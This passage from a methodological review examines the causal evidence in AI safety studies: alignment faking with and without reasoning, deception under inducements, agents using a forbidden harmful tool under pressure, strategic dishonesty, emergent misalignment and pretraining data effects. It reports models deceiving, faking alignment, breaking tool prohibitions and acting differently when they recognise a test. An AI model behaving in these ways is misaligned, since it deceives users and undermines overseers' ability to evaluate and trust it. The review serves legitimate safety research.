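| 14B | 3.9% | 2.2% | −1.7 |
| 32B | 5.1% | 19.4% | +14.3 |
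| Average | 3.6% | 5.5% | +1.9 |

The paper's text swaps the two averages, giving 3.6% for reasoning, but the individual models' results confirm the order shown here. The difference was not significant (p = 0.49), and the paper concludes that faking is "driven more by post-training alignment choices than by reasoning ability".

Four pairs are too few to support that conclusion. If reasoning had no effect, each pair would be equally likely to show a rise or a fall, and the chance of all four changing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. This is the lowest p-value that a two-sided sign test on four pairs can give, so the p-value can't fall below 0.05, however large the effect. The test would need at least six pairs for that. The actual result, three falls and one rise, gives p = 0.625. The paper's own test did not use the pairing and compared the four rates with reasoning to the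 four without. It could have reached significance only if every rate in one group had been higher than every rate in the other.

The average also hides a clear result in the 32B model, where the rise of 14 points is about six times its standard error over five repeated runs. The runs used the same questions, so the effect might differ on others, but for these questions it is very unlikely to be noise. Four pairs can show whether reasoning changes this model's behaviour, but not whether it usually changes models' behaviour.

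The contrast between models with and without reasoning was probably weaker than it sounds, because the prompt asked every model to weigh the options in a scratchpad before choosing, so even models with reasoning switched off had to deliberate a little. The paper has no better evidence for its alternative explanation, since its comparison before and after preference training was also non-significant.

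### Making a model deliberate before it answers

Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, varied the amount of deliberation more directly. They presented models with dilemmas, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work, and asked which of two options was better. Being honest meant losing something, such as a pay rise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The experiment measures the advice a model gives, but the model might act differently if it faced the situation itself.

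In one condition, the researchers measured the probabilities the model gave the two options immediately after the dilemma, without deliberation. In the others, they told the model to deliberate before deciding, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no set length. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen 3 and one of Olmo 3, and separately tested Gemini 3 Flash at three reasoning levels.

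Without deliberation, the models favoured the honest option in about 80% of cases. Deliberation made all the model families more honest, and longer deliberation generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest, but its reasoning level made almost no difference. Because the weights, the dilemma and the cost were the same in each comparison, differences between developers can't explain these results. Models tended to choose whichever option came last, but the researchers randomised the order, and honesty rose in both orders for nearly every combination of model and deliberation length.

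The experiment shows that telling a model to deliberate changes its answer, but the change could have several causes. Models might find good arguments for honesty while writing, in which case another model should be able to predict the decision from the text. Yuan and colleagues cut off deliberations by Gemma 3 27B before the decision and asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. Gemini was right for about 97% of the deliberations that led to honest advice but only 53% of those that led to deceptive advice, where guessing would give 50%. In some cases the instruction alone changed the answer, before the model had written any deliberation. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the writing, researchers need to test the model when it has been told to deliberate but has not yet written anything, as well as when it answers directly and when it deliberates in full.

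Yuan and colleagues offer another explanation, that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones, so that any disturbance tends to push a model towards honesty. Rewording the dilemma or generating the answer again did reverse deceptive answers more often than honest ones. But this alone wouldn't make a model more honest on average. Suppose 80% of answers are honest at first, a share d of the deceptive answers becomes honest, and a share h of the honest ones becomes deceptive. Honesty then changes by

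0.2d − 0.8h,

which is positive only if d is more than four times h. A model that simply drew each answer again at random, with an 80% chance of honesty, would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones, and its overall honesty would stay the same. The instability of deceptive answers can explain the gain only if it is greater than the models' general preference for honesty would produce anyway.

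### Switching reasoning on and training a model to reason

These experiments can't show the effect of training a model to reason, and neither can Li and colleagues' comparisons with reasoning switched on and off. A hypothetical example with one base model separates that effect from the effect of deliberating.

| Unsafe rate | Answers at once | Deliberates first |
|---|---|---|
| Not trained to reason | 30% | 24% |
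| Trained to reason | 38% | 20% |

In the trained model, switching deliberation on lowers the unsafe rate by 18 points. The training raises the rate by 8 points when the model answers at once and lowers it by 4 points when the model deliberates. Replacing an untrained model that answers at once with a trained one that deliberates lowers the rate by 10 points. All four figures are effects of "reasoning" in some sense, but someone who used the 18-point fall to predict how the training affects quick answers would wrongly expect the unsafe rate to fall.

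The Qwen3 experiment compares the two cells of the lower row. The main experiment by Yuan and colleagues is closer to the upper row, because its open-weight models were trained to follow instructions but not specifically to write out their reasoning. In the hospital study, Nakao and Takemoto switched extended reasoning off wherever they could, so comparing their reasoning models with the others would mostly compare cells in the left-hand column. A study that compares ordinary models with reasoning models as people normally use them compares cells on the diagonal from 30% to 20%, and its result also includes the effects of all the differences between developers. Studies of reasoning could therefore disagree even if every measurement were correct.

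### Changing the situation around the model

Researchers can also keep the model and its settings the same and change the task. *PropensityBench* had 12 models act as agents with two tools for completing a task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, for example by setting deadlines or threatening to replace it.

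Without pressure, the agents used the harmful tool in 18.6% of scenarios on average. With the full series of pressure messages, they used it in 46.9%, and the rate rose in all 12 models. Part of this rise comes from the way the benchmark counts. A scenario counts as harmful if the agent uses the harmful tool at any of up to 13 levels, from no pressure to the maximum, so a longer run gives the agent more chances to use it. If an agent had an independent 18.6% chance of using the tool at each of 13 levels, it would do so in 93% of scenarios even if pressure had no effect. The chances aren't independent, since an agent that resists once in a scenario will probably resist again, but repetition alone could still account for much of the rise. Researchers could measure its effect by running the same scenarios with an equally long series of neutral messages.

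Repetition is less likely to explain the differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash started at almost the same rate, 3.6% and 3.7%. After the pressure messages, Claude's rate was 12.2% and Gemini's was 77.8%. Both had the same maximum number of levels, so they must have responded differently to the pressure, the repeated failures of the safe tool, or both.

The benchmark's other experiment avoids the counting problem. The researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but did not change its function or the warnings. Both versions included the full series of pressure messages. With the harmless name, use of the tool rose in all 12 models, by an average of 17.3 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 15.8% to 59.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, already near 78%, rose by less than a point.

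Pairing the two rates for each of these 12 models more than halves the standard error of the average change. The standard error is 3.9 points based on the published rates, but it would have been about 9 points if the two sets of rates had come from 24 unrelated models. The same 17.3-point difference would then have fallen just short of significance.

The same panel provides very little evidence about capability. *PropensityBench* concludes from its correlation of about 0.10 that capability and safety are largely decoupled. With only 12 models, the Fisher interval runs from about −0.50 to +0.64, so capability might be associated with substantially safer or substantially less safe behaviour. The panel can establish the effect of a tool's name because each model is compared with itself, but capability varies only between models.

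However, an effect found this way is only an effect of the situation. Renaming a tool can show that a model relies on the name, but not which part of its training made it do so. A researcher who asks whether more capable models are less easily misled by names has to correlate capability with the size of the effect across models, and that correlation has all the problems of a cross-sectional study.

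### When pressure reverses a ranking

The situation can also determine which models look safest. Xu and colleagues wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one with an inducement to deceive, such as a reward for success or a lack of checks. The facts, files and tools were the same in both. They tested nine models on tasks that involved using tools, writing code or managing a long process. Deception rose in all 27 combinations of model and type of task, by an average of 41.6 points. These are the rates for the long tasks.

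| Model | Neutral | With inducement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 21.7% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 33.1% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 50.5% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.7% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58.3% | 83.3% |

Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest deception rate in the neutral version and the highest with an inducement. Claude Opus 5 went from the highest rate to the third lowest. The rank correlation between the neutral and induced rates is −0.10, so the neutral results would not help predict which models deceive most under inducement. The corresponding correlations are +0.48 for tool use and +0.63 for coding. A cross-sectional study would find Grok much safer than Claude Opus if it used only the neutral long tasks, and the opposite if it used only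 the induced versions. Any property that distinguishes the two developers' models could therefore appear to be a risk factor in one study and protective in the other.

Five models have rates above 90% with an inducement, so their order means little. The 16-point gap between Grok and Claude Opus is harder to dismiss. The grader, Claude Fable 5, could also have influenced the results, because it could see whether each task contained an inducement. If a mention of a reward made it more likely to flag a response, some of the rise would come from the grading. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of its verdicts in a sample of 100, but only reviewers who couldn't see the inducement would rule this out.

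Deception can fall as inducements are added. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements in tool-use tasks for Claude Opus 5, the deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. They suggest that several inducements together make the manipulation more obvious. But they always added the inducements in the same order, starting with an incentive and ending with an opportunity to deceive unnoticed. The number of inducements therefore changed together with their type, which confounds the comparison even within a single model. The fall might be due to one particular inducement.

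### Changing what happens inside the model

A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can change them without altering the weights or the prompt. For a trait such as dishonesty, they first look for a direction, which is a pattern of activations that distinguishes honest from dishonest cases. They then steer the model by adding or subtracting this pattern while it writes its answer, and measure how its behaviour changes.

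*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* derived such a direction from 306 true statements. The model read each one twice, once when told to pretend to be an honest person and once when told to pretend to be a dishonest one. The paper reports that steering with this direction changes dishonest behaviour, and concludes that the feature is a cause of it.

The main objection is that the direction may represent more than dishonesty. The statement was the same in both cases, so its wording can't explain the difference between them. But an instruction to play a dishonest person might also activate ideas of villains, fiction or disobedience, and steering would change those too. The researchers checked their measure of dishonesty on mathematics problems, where they could verify the answers, and in larger models it reliably separated correct answers from deliberately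 wrong ones. This supports treating the direction as a sign of dishonesty. It is weaker evidence about steering, because changing the direction can affect other behaviour even if the direction is a reliable sign of dishonesty.

A change in activations could also alter behaviour simply by disturbing the model. Yuan and colleagues added random noise to the activations at every step of the answer. The noise was 2% as large as the last token's embedding, the model's numerical representation of the last piece of text. Although the noise had no connection with honesty, it reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones. An experiment that steers a model away from deception should also try steering in random directions at the same strength. If these reduce deception just as much, the effect is not specific to the chosen direction.

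The same method can help show whether models behave better because they recognise a test. A researcher would find a direction that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, weaken it and run the same scenarios again. If the unsafe rate rises, recognition may have been keeping it down. But tests also tend to have a distinctive format and unusually dramatic stakes, so weakening the direction might also make the model less aware of the possible harm. Steering with random directions wouldn't reveal this problem, so the researcher would also need to steer with directions for fiction or high stakes, and check that the model can still recognise a harmful request and complete ordinary tasks. If only the test direction raises the unsafe rate and these abilities stay the same, test recognition becomes the most plausible explanation for that model's behaviour in those scenarios.

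## Training experiments that set the property

Steering and reasoning switches alter a model that already exists, so they can't show what its training did. To learn that, researchers have to train models themselves and choose which ones get the property. A developer's budget, caution and timing then don't influence that choice. This removes every arrow into the property from the causal graph, and so every back-door path, including paths through variables nobody has thought of. The difference in average unsafe rates between the models with the property and those without it then estimates the effect without any adjustment.

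### What has to stay the same

In these experiments, researchers vary one factor and keep the rest of the architecture, training data and post-training the same. This takes care, because removing text from a dataset also makes it smaller. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and repeated some of the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens (words or pieces of words), 550 billion.

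Training a model on the same documents more than once may have effects of its own. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by leaving harmful documents in every batch but excluding them from the filtered model's training loss. The filtered and unfiltered models processed identical batches, though the filtered one learned from about 5% fewer tokens. When researchers add text instead of filtering it out, the comparison also requires extra text for the control models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gave its control models the same amount of added text, but on unrelated subjects.

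Models trained the same way still differ by chance, so each condition needs several runs with different seeds. If the unsafe rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, the difference between two conditions with k runs each has a standard error of s√(2/k). With only one run per condition, a researcher can't estimate s. Graders also shouldn't know which condition a response comes from. A grader who expects the filtered model to be safer may judge its ambiguous answers more leniently.

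### How much depends on the training run

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of a model's behaviour is due to chance in training. They started with 75 base models, each with 1 billion parameters, from the public collection DataDecide. The models cover 25 data recipes (choices of text sources, filtering and mixing), with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their seed. Chang and colleagues gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

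Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times. All the prompts used some method of getting round safety training. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal, and a model's failure rate on a prompt was its share of non-refusals. To see whether two models fail on the same prompts, Chang and colleagues correlated their failure rates across prompts and corrected for the noise from estimating each rate with only 20 responses.

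| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, but separate runs (one recipe only) | 0.844 |
| The same data, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Two copies of one pretraining run fail on nearly the same prompts. A new run on the same data greatly changes which prompts the model fails on, and changing the data as well adds little further difference. These three comparisons rank in the same order in all 25 recipes.

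The 0.844 comes from pretraining one model twice more from its original seed. The reruns were only slightly more like the original than models with new seeds were. Graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which probably caused tiny rounding differences that grew during training. A seed therefore doesn't fully determine a large model. Even an experiment that changes a single factor can only compare averages over runs, because nobody can produce exactly the model that would have existed without the change.

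The data matter more for how often a model fails. The data recipe accounts for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). This is compatible with the correlations, since a recipe can raise the failure rate on all prompts without changing which ones cause the most failures.

About half of the differences between these models are due to chance. A single model's rate estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, and the recipes' averages have a standard deviation of only 3.5 points. When two recipes were compared using one model from each, their order was wrong in 23.4% of cases, judged by the average of all six models per recipe. The true error rate is probably a little higher, because each average includes the model being checked. Using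 three pretraining runs per recipe reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

Rankings of attack methods are even less stable. The method that worked best on one model also worked best on another copy of the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs when the second model came from a different run with the same data.

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. The average failure rate was 52.8% by its labels, but 27.8% after a correction based on human labels. Such errors could also exaggerate the agreement between copies of one run, because the copies write nearly identical answers. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had written them. By their labels, the correlation between copies of the same run was 0.156 higher than between models from different runs (interval 0.036 to 0.294). By WildGuard's labels,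 it was 0.203 higher.

The labelling also shows why blinding matters. One of the two researchers had registered the study's predictions in advance and was much more likely to call a response a refusal. The two disagreed 152 times over whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 145 of those cases this researcher chose refusal. Neither knew which model had written the response, so this tendency had no obvious way to favour the prediction. Each researcher's labels, taken alone, also gave a similar difference (0.144 and 0.124).

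### A ceiling on correlations

A model's overall failure rate in this study is the sum of three parts:

rate = recipe average + deviation of the run + deviation of the post-training seed

Any property of a recipe, such as how strictly its creators filtered the text, is the same for all models trained on it. The property can therefore be systematically related only to the recipe average. In a panel with one model per recipe, its expected correlation with the measured rate is approximately

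correlation with the recipe averages × √(recipe's share of the variance).

Even a property that perfectly predicted the recipe averages would correlate with the rates at only about √0.49 = 0.70. This again follows from the attenuation formula, with chance in training in place of measurement error. The correlation can exceed 0.70 by luck in a small panel, but it shouldn't in a large one.

Averaging all six models of each recipe reduces the chance variation. The recipe's share of the variance becomes

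0.49 / (0.49 + 0.32/3 + 0.19/6) = 0.78,

and the ceiling rises to √0.78, or 0.88. Other designs fall in between.

| Models per recipe | Recipe's share | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 49% | 0.70 |
| One pretraining run, six post-training seeds | 58% | 0.76 |
| Three pretraining runs, one post-training seed each | 74% | 0.86 |
| Three pretraining runs, two post-training seeds each | 78% | 0.88 |

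These figures come from small models and have wide intervals. Given the interval for the recipe's share alone, the one-model ceiling could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.84.

The ceiling also depends on how much the models in a panel differ. Chang and colleagues' models had similar rates because they all had the same size and safety training. In the hospital study, the rates had a standard deviation of 27.8 points. If chance in training also moved those rates by 3.44 points, it would account for less than 2% of their variance, and the ceiling would be about 0.99. Chance in training therefore matters more when comparing similar models than when comparing models that range from very cautious to very compliant.

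### Inducing misalignment and reversing it

To save compute, many experiments start from a finished model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned each of three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then fine-tuned the altered models again, this time on correct trivia answers or secure code.

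After each stage, the models answered 320 prompts written to provoke abuse, stereotyping or harmful advice. GPT-4.1 graded ten responses to each prompt, and only the most harmful of the ten counted. These are the average scores across the three model sizes, where 0 is harmless and 1 is overtly harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Original models | After wrong or insecure answers | After correct or secure answers |
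|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

A second round of fine-tuning lowered the score in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. This counts against the possibility, which also applies to the medical models, that the rise from 0.07 to 0.71 was due to further training of any kind and not to the wrong answers. If fine-tuning alone were the whole cause, a second round should have raised the score again or left it unchanged. The fall also makes it less likely that a gradual change in the grader or the test explains the results, because that change would have had to reverse direction just when the training data did.

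With some further assumptions, the three trivia scores separate the effect of the content from that of fine-tuning. Suppose that every round of fine-tuning adds c to the score, that wrong answers add b, and that correct answers take b away again. Then

b + c = 0.71 − 0.07 = 0.64

−b + c = 0.43 − 0.71 = −0.28,

which gives b = 0.46 and c = 0.18, so the wrong answers would account for most of the rise. But 800 correct answers may have undone only part of the damage, in which case c could be smaller or even zero. Fine-tuning the original models on the correct answers from the start would measure c directly.

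The full model recovered best from the trivia training, falling from 0.80 to 0.18. The nano model trained on code went from 0.21 to 0.23, a change too small to distinguish from noise. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that both susceptibility and recovery could depend on model size. However, they trained nano at a twentieth of the larger models' learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. This difference, rather than size, could explain nano's results. The trivia and code experiments also differed in the number of examples and in how many the model processed at each step, so the subject matter may not explain why trivia did more damage.

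The study's 15 models are three originals, six altered versions and six reversed versions. Each result therefore comes from a single fine-tuned model, and repeated training runs might give different results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment across seeds in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

### Changing the pretraining text

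Researchers can also test whether unsafe behaviour comes from a model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on web text with and without documents they had flagged as related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on a test of biological-threat knowledge that didn't show the answer options, but their knowledge of other subjects was unaffected.

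The effect of filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about the removed subjects, more than ten times as many as existing post-training protections withstood. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. But the researchers did not train the models to follow instructions, so the experiment shows the effect on the models' knowledge and not on the behaviour of an assistant built from them. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it.

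O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data would work as well for behaviour as it does for specific facts. Such facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. They cite earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and one on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose misaligned actions in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's. All four models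 then answered two sets of questions, each question offering a misaligned and an aligned action. The invented documents covered the scenarios in only one of the sets.

| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

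The best comparison is between the two models trained on added documents, because their documents were similar in number, covered the same scenarios, and differed mainly in what the AI did. That difference changed the rate by 42 points in the covered scenarios and 34 points in the others. Comparing either model with the ordinary one would also include the effect of training on more text about AI in such situations.

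The rise from 45% to 51% is much weaker evidence that stories of misaligned AI cause misalignment. A model with no preference would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the added text may only have removed a slight preference for the aligned one. The rise could also be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their error bars cover different prompt wordings, not different training runs. If their models varied by chance as much as Chang and colleagues' did, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of nearly 5 points. Variation of that size could explain the 6-point rise, but not the effect of the aligned examples.

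### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a standard instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned examples chose misaligned actions in 9% of cases and the ordinary model in 34%. The model trained on misaligned examples now chose them less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but with one run per condition, the difference could also be chance. Either way, testing only the base models would have been misleading about how the finished assistants behave.

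Other experiments find benefits from starting safety training in pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models trained to comment on the safety of text during both pretraining and post-training with models trained to do so only during post-training. Training in both stages raised the share of unsafe responses that the models recognised from 80% to 91%, but also slightly increased false alarms. Later fine-tuning quickly erased the habit of commenting when a model had learned it only in post-training.

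Researchers disagree about how early in training to add examples of aligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, the resulting model made misaligned choices in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. Minder and colleagues found that timing mattered much more. They inserted short first-person comments about values into roughly 10% of the pretraining documents, either from the start or only near the end, and trained both versions on the same tokens. Only the models trained with the comments from the start made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Late comments worked at least as well for resisting attacks.

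The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of test. Tice and colleagues added documents about AI safety, and they drew even the test scenarios those documents didn't cover from writing in the same field. Minder and colleagues' training text never targeted the dilemmas in their test. The benefit they found also depended on post-training that matched the values in the comments, and it shrank when they used ordinary answers instead.

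Baines and colleagues found that a very small amount of later training can cancel the effect of earlier training. They invented a setting in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that described dispatchers following the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In new cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, it followed the charter only 13% of the time.

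In conversation, both versions continued to describe and endorse the charter at about the same rate. A study that measured only what the models said about their principles would have found no effect from the 164 examples.

### Cost and scale

Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI training, which is why they could not repeat them with other seeds. Chang and colleagues needed about 745 processor hours to pretrain a model with 1 billion parameters and about 32 to post-train and test it. Given these costs and their variance estimates, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to use about

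√((745/32) × (0.19/0.32)) ≈ 4

post-training seeds for each pretraining run. When the pretrained models are already public, as they were in this study, that part of the cost disappears.

Changing only the last part of pretraining also takes less compute, but the researcher still has to repeat post-training for every version. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a shortcut in which the researcher trains a small add-on to the base model on the new documents and transfers it to the finished assistant. The results resembled those of adding the documents before post-training, but that comparison used only 200,000 instruction examples, a fraction of what commercial developers use. The paper also warns that the shortcut may fail when post-training has to act on a behaviour the model already has, for example to train it out of cheating.

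An experiment on small models can miss an effect that appears in larger ones. Baines and colleagues' added documents influenced models with 12 billion parameters or more, but no amount of them changed the behaviour of a Gemma model with 4 billion. In Minder and colleagues' study, starting early improved results on the moral dilemmas by about 4 points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones. The larger models also read five times as much text, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

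Most of these experiments also use simpler post-training than commercial developers do. When Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, the effect of the charter documents on one Gemma model fell from 34 points to 8.

### Changes that come bundled

Setting a property experimentally rules out a common cause of the property and the behaviour, but researchers may change more than they intend. Tice and colleagues flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents by searching for listed terms, then replaced them with repeats of other documents. The filtered model was trained on less of whatever else the flagged documents contained, and on some text twice. Any of these changes could have contributed to the fall from 45% to 31%.

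An extra training condition can test an alternative explanation for a result. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final 500 million tokens. The safety text for one branch contained 219 million tokens, so the branch trained on it more than once. To test whether this repetition caused the text's effect on how well refusals survived later training, the researchers trained another branch on a single pass through the text and repeated the later training with three seeds. The single pass reproduced most of the effect.

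Chang and colleagues' data recipes also differ in several ways at once: their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates all vary. The 49% share shows that the choice of recipe affects the failure rate, but not which of these features is responsible.

### Models built to misbehave

In some of these experiments, the models misbehave because researchers trained them on data written to cause misbehaviour. A model trained on wrong trivia answers may be harmful for different reasons from one that became unsafe in ordinary training, so a fix for one may not work for the other. Such an experiment shows that a factor can cause unsafe behaviour, but not that it explains the differences between released models.

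Experiments that remove text developers actually train on are more relevant to ordinary models. Tice and colleagues, for example, removed discussion of AI that came from the web, not from the researchers. Their filtered model made misaligned choices less often, which suggests that ordinary discussion of AI contributes to misalignment, although the filter changed other things too.

Tice and colleagues also found that their pretraining changes did not prevent emergent misalignment. Even the models pretrained on aligned examples, which had the lowest rates of unsafe behaviour to begin with, became misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly unsafe data. A property that lowers the rate of unsafe behaviour in an ordinary model may therefore give little protection against misbehaviour that someone later trains into it.

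## Carrying a causal finding to other models

A training experiment measures the effect of a property in the models the researchers trained. Developers and regulators usually want to know about other models, where the effect may be larger, smaller or absent.

### Reweighting an effect

Suppose that reasoning training raises the unsafe rate by 5 points in models without safety training and by 1 point in models with it. Safety training is then an effect modifier, a variable that changes the size of an effect. The average effect in a new set of models is

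average effect = Σ (effect in group g) × (share of the new set in group g).

If reasoning training raises the unsafe rate by 5 points in models without safety training and by 1 point in models with it, its average effect on a new set of models depends on the mix. When 80% of the new models lack safety training, the average rises by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points. When only 20% lack it, the average rises by 1.8 points.

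Under the general definition in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012), an effect is transportable if researchers can calculate it for a new population from the original experiment and observations of the new population, using a causal graph that marks where the two populations differ.

*From Subgroups to Population Composition* (Cheung, Shi et al., 2026) repeats this kind of calculation for a range of population mixes, using survey data on drought and child health. Drought raised the risk of stunted growth by an estimated 1.4 percentage points in the survey sample, but by 3.3 points in a hypothetical population where no mother had any education. The estimates follow a curve as the mix changes, although a weighted average of two constant effects has to follow a straight line. The curve may mean that the adjustment for confounders worked better at some mixes than at others. A similar curve in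 a study of AI models would be a reason to check the estimates before interpreting them.

Reweighting by the wrong variable can introduce an error. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) discusses applying a result from one city to New York. If the cities have different age distributions and age modifies the effect, researchers should reweight by age. The result applies unchanged if the cities differ only in language skills, which are correlated with age but affect neither the treatment nor the outcome.

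Reweighting by whether a model has a published safety report could mislead researchers in the same way. Suppose half of the tested models have had safety training, and 80% of these have a report, compared with 20% of the others. The effect of reasoning training then averages 1.8 points among models with a report and 4.2 among models without one. If a law made every developer publish a report but nobody changed how they train models, the average effect would remain 3 points, whereas a researcher who reweighted by reports would predict 1.8.

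### When the target lies outside the tested range

Reweighting requires every group in the new set to appear in the experiment. A new frontier model may combine a size, a training method and a set of tools that no tested model had, so the experiment provides no measured effect to reweight. If such models make up 30% of the new set, and their effect could be anywhere from −10 to +10 points, the average effect for the whole set is uncertain by 3 points in either direction. If the target is a single model of this kind, the experiment alone doesn't narrow the range of possible effects.

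Even within the tested range, groups with no tested models are common, because each yes-or-no modifier doubles the number of groups. Five modifiers define 32 groups, which is more than the number of models in most training experiments.

Predicting the effect in an untested model requires an assumption about how the effect varies between models, and the prediction depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of the original rate. Suppose that reasoning training raised the unsafe rate from 50% to 55% in models without safety training and from 10% to 11% in models with it. The effects are 5 points and 1 point, but both are increases of a tenth. If a new model has an unsafe rate of 2%, an increase of a tenth would bring it to 2.2% and an increase of 1 point would bring it to 3%, and the experiment is consistent with both predictions.

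Within the tested range, effects in percentage points are also easier to carry over to a new population than ratios. According to *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025), carrying over a difference requires knowing only the new population's makeup, while carrying over a ratio also requires knowing how often the outcome occurs in that population without the treatment.

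Researchers can deal with missing groups by changing the question slightly. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes modifying the target population for only some of the variables. For example, a researcher could keep a frontier model's safety training and tools as the target, but estimate the effect at the largest size tested. The researcher should tell readers that the result describes a hypothetical smaller model.

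### Designs with different weaknesses

A panel of released models can include large commercial systems, but it can't rule out differences between developers as the cause. An experiment on small models rules out those differences, but its result may not apply to larger models. If both designs show that a property raises the unsafe rate, the finding is wrong only if both results are wrong in the same direction. If each had a 30% chance of such an error and the errors were independent, the chance of both would be 9%. If both used the same biased grader, that chance could be as high as 30%.

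Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, combined the two designs to study how models fail. They asked whether a model's errors are consistent, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or vary from one attempt to the next. For most tests, they gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

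Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other.

The released models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. On science questions, safety questions and software repairs, the models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were less consistent than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

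*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that the questions could still explain why models' errors are less consistent when they reason for longer. In any model, a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. In the hot mess paper itself, when Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. The association between error-incoherence and the length of a model's unprompted reasoning therefore doesn't show that making the model reason for longer makes its errors less consistent.

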